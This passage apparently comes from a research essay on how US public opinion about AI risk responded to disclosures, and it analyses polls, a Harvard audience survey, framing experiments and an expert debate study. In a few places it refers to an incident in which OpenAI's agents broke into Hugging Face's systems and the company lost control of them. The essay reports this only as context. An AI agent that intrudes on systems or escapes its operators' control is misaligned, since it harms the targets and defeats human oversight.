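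Other attitudes changed considerably in the year or so before the incidents. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a sharp rise in the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and a similar change in views of AI in education. Gallup (2026) also found that more people expected job losses. The margins in the table are rough calculations from published margins or sample sizes, assuming the two polls in each pair were about the same size.

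| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change in points | Margin for the change | Disclosures in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park) | 38%, 2022 | 52%, 2023 | +14 | 3 | No |
| Same | 52%, 2023 | 52%, June 2026 | 0 | 3 | No |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | +14 | 4 | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54%, April 2025 | 64%, March 2026 | +10 | 4 | No |
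| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 | +6 | 3 | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 | 4 | Yes |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | 4 | Some |

Public opinion of AI can therefore change quickly, but these polls show no clear change after the disclosures, perhaps partly because the questions were about everyday life and society in general. An agent that breaks into a software company's computers has little obvious effect on a respondent's daily life, and a respondent could be alarmed by the news without changing their answer.

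YouGov's repeated question about AI ending the human race is closer to the subject. YouGov (2023) found that 46% were concerned about this in April 2023, and a smaller poll by YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. A survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* found 36% in late 2024. YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, which is barely more than chance could produce. Concern fell by about ten points and regained most of that before the incidents, so a small change after July 2026 would be hard to distinguish from this kind of drift.

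The disclosures may also have had an effect too small for a poll to detect. Suppose half of Americans heard about the attacks and one in 20 of them switched to a more negative answer. The national figure would rise by 2.5 points. More than six million adults would have changed their minds, but polls of about 1,300 people couldn't reliably show the rise.

A steady national average can also hide larger shifts in opposite directions. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only one point between 2024 and 2026. But it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Chance alone is unlikely to explain changes this large, even though margins of error are wider for age groups than for the whole sample.

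Polls from the autumn give little evidence of which way opinion moved. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults gave that answer. YouGov (2026) had put the figure at 71% in May. Differences between the pollsters are a more likely explanation for the gap than a fall in Americans' worry about the pace of AI after the attacks, because AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while YouGov's members sign themselves up. Roser's comparison appeared on 16 November, but the latest of its five surveys, by Ipsos, ended on 13 October.

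Surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center could provide better evidence. The centre asked the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again between mid-June and mid-July (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). It completed nearly all of the second round before Hugging Face announced the attack, so a third round could be compared with two earlier ones.

### A growing gap between liberals and conservatives

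Liberals have become more concerned about AI ending humanity, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. YouGov found that between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If everyone had responded to the same news in the same way, both groups should have become more worried.

The gap between the parties is recent, but it had begun to open before the July attacks. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. A year later, Roser notes, the figures were 49% and 56%. Clearer Thinking, a research group, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

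The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But CBS News found in the same month that views of AI didn't closely follow age or party. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, yet similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

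Political loyalty may explain the division better than opinions of AI companies do. Donald Trump's support for fast development gives his opponents a reason to worry and his supporters a reason not to. Liberals may also trust the companies less than conservatives do, but within each political group, the polls don't compare people who trust the companies with people who don't.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

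Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at Soares's March 2026 talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%.

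That increase makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. People who had heard less about the subject changed their answers more often:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
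|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts is a difference of only two people, so it may mean nothing. Listeners who already knew the argument may have changed their views less because hearing it again gave them little new evidence, rather than because they were stubborn.

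But listeners who already knew the arguments arrived with about the same estimates as newcomers. If the arguments had permanently convinced them at first hearing, their estimates should have been higher. Perhaps they had also heard good counterarguments, or perhaps the effect of a first hearing wears off. A survey of the same audience some months later could show whether the newcomers' estimates had fallen back.

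People who say they know more about AI are sometimes more worried about it. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reports, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

The Harvard survey had weaknesses beyond its self-selected audience. Soares helped write the study of his own talk, and no comparison group heard a different one. Listeners may have felt some pressure to agree, even though their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the reported change is too large. Respondents also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, and the discussion could have changed how much they thought they had known.

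### Headlines and short texts

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by giving different material to different people. The University of Zurich paper *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

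The catastrophe headlines made participants more afraid of catastrophe, so alarming messages also affect people who haven't bought tickets to hear them. Participants still worried more about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe, and the headlines didn't distract them from those harms.

This is good evidence about individual readers, who can worry about two things at once, but weaker evidence about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures limited time, so catastrophic risk could still displace other subjects there without reducing anyone's concern about them.

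In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field had experts rate the same nine statements before and after reading one of four passages. Three of the passages warned about powerful technology, including an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that focuses on technologies other than AI. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction. It serves as a baseline, since people might change an answer just because they were asked twice.

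Field's design is stronger than the Harvard survey's, but his sample is small. With 111 experts and four passages, only about 28 people read each one. Two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale after reading for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is more than a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. A few pages of text could change experts' views by a smaller but still useful amount, and the study could miss it.

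People may also accept that a risk is real without wanting to do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages for their potential to mobilise people, and existential risk was the weakest theme. The paper suggests that reminders of death make people defensive, that most people underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and that they struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Defensiveness can't be the whole explanation, because the catastrophe headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did frighten people. The difficulty of connecting extinction to everyday life fits both results better. The ranking in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is a poor guide to what people believe, because its authors work for campaigning and policy organisations and want to know which messages will produce public pressure.

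The same paper reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and several international summits, then rose in late August 2025 after reports that a teenager had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. Parents could easily imagine this happening to their own child. The attack on Hugging Face had no victims of that kind, which may help explain why the polls changed so little. The attack can still persuade people when someone explains it to them, as Engagious found when it included it in its August 2026 script.

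### When informed people argue at length

In a much more demanding test of arguments, the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptical and concerned participants spend eight weeks in 2023 reading each other's material, debating and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from about 250 times.

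The participants had presumably met many of the arguments before, so their small changes resemble those of the Harvard listeners who knew the arguments best. The institute concluded that misunderstanding each other's case probably wasn't the main reason the two sides disagreed. Broader differences in worldview seemed more important, such as how quickly each side expected the world to change and how much weight it gave to theoretical arguments.

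This is the best evidence that prior beliefs can outlast a long and careful argument. But those beliefs were about how the world works. A sceptic who expects institutions to adapt to new dangers may not particularly trust OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that the two groups kept disagreeing because they trusted companies to different degrees.

### Information that divides people

An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, shows how information can divide opinion. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) questioned more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about the subject. Some read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, while others received no such information.

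People who had not read the account held similar opinions, whatever their cultural values. Reading it moved opinions in opposite directions. People who favoured individual freedom and traditional authority tended to see mainly benefits, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility tended to see mainly risks.

Trust in AI companies could divide people in the same way. Suppose trusting and distrustful people both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and then read about the Hugging Face attack. Trusting readers lower their estimate to 7% because OpenAI investigated and published its findings, while distrustful readers raise theirs to 13% because OpenAI lost control of its agents. If the groups are equally large, the average remains 10%, and a poll that reports only the average would show no effect.

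The Harvard results look different. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it. If the discussion had divided the audience as the nanotechnology account divided its readers, more people should have lowered their estimates. But an audience for a talk by Soares may have included few people who trusted AI companies.

A gap can widen without people twisting the evidence to suit their attitudes. As in the earlier example of an independent test, a trusting and a distrustful reader can accept the same bad news and still move further apart, because only the trusting reader expects the company to handle the danger well. In the nanotechnology pattern, by contrast, the groups move in opposite directions. YouGov's liberals and conservatives match neither pattern exactly, since one group became more worried and the other did not change.

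Neither the Harvard survey nor Field's measured how much respondents trusted AI companies, so their data can't show whether trust affected how people responded to the arguments. Researchers could test this by measuring participants' trust some weeks before giving a random half of them an account of the Hugging Face attack, so that the account couldn't influence the trust measure. They would then ask everyone for a risk estimate and compare the account's effect on trusting and distrustful people.

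Such a study needs a large sample. Splitting participants into two equal groups by level of trust doubles the variance (statistical uncertainty) of the effect measured in each group, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles it again. If 2,000 people are enough to detect an average effect of a given size, detecting an equally large difference between the groups takes about 8,000. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments.
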